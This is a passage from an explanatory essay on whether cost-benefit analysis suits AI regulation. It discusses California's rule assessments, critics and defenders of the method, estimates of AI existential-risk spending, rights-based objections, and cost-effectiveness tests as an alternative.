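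California's experience gives the defenders some support. Genest and Williams could find the growth mistake because the economists had published their method. If the agency had only said that the rules would greatly reduce cybercrime, nobody could have shown that it was wrong by a factor of ten. Still, a mistake may go uncorrected even after someone finds it.

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling set out the main case against cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that companies can estimate what compliance will cost them, while many of the benefits have no market price and are left out of the total. Heinzerling also objected that many of the expensive measures in comparisons like Tengs and Graham's had never come into force, so there was no spending to redirect. California's analysis of its rules on automated decisions fits their criticism closely, since the agency counted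 developers' time but not the discrimination avoided. Its analysis of cybercrime doesn't fit, because the agency's estimate of the benefits was far too high. The method seems to favour whichever costs or benefits have a data series.

Defenders reply that analysts can use break-even analysis when a benefit has no price. Federal guidance for agencies, Circular A-4, has recommended it since 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism. It would have improved California's assessment, because readers could have judged whether preventing four bad decisions per business was realistic. It works less well when nobody can judge what is realistic, as with a reduction of one in 1.3 million.

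Even people who favour cost-benefit analysis disagree about rare catastrophes. The economist Charles Jones applied the method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to limit a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19, and that many experts consider the risk from AI at least as large. He concludes that spending 1% of GDP or more each year could be justified, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, enough to pay for 30,000 audits at $10 million each. So cost-benefit analysis doesn't necessarily favour weak regulation of AI. But Jones's conclusion depends on experts' guesses about the danger and on how much the spending would reduce it, and a sceptic using lower estimates could reach the opposite conclusion.

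The FRONTIER Act would weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, which would likewise give a great deal of power to whoever chooses the probability of catastrophe. Sunstein himself, in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), accepts that when officials can't assign probabilities, it is sometimes reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. For AI, this would favour audits and other cheap precautions. It could also favour banning a useful technology, so somebody still has to consider what benefits would be lost.

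Better data wouldn't answer the objection about rights. Suppose hiring software can't assess deaf applicants in video interviews. Fixing it would cost $5 million, and without the fix 500 people would each lose $2,000, a total of $1 million. The fix would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but most people would say that the applicants are entitled to fair treatment whatever the total. American disability law is roughly consistent with that view. An employer can refuse an adjustment that would cause undue hardship, but not merely because the adjustment costs more than the applicant would gain.

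The legal scholar Margot Kaminski raised a related concern in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), that regulating AI as a set of risks tends to neglect harms that are hard to quantify. The same disagreement resurfaced in November 2025, when more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the EU's digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights while the Commission was promoting the savings. Neither side's figures could settle the dispute, because the groups didn't accept that lower administrative costs could make up for weaker rights.

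A cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, so nobody has to put a price on fairness. If a written interview would give deaf applicants an equal chance for $200,000, the employer should offer that instead of spending $5 million on new software. The test also works for safety when the results can be measured. A hospital could compare the cost of preventing each missed collapsed lung by retraining its software with the cost of doing so by having a second radiologist read more X-rays. For catastrophic risks, a developer can at least use the test to consider whether $10 million would do more good spent on an audit or on protecting its model weights, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much safety to require.
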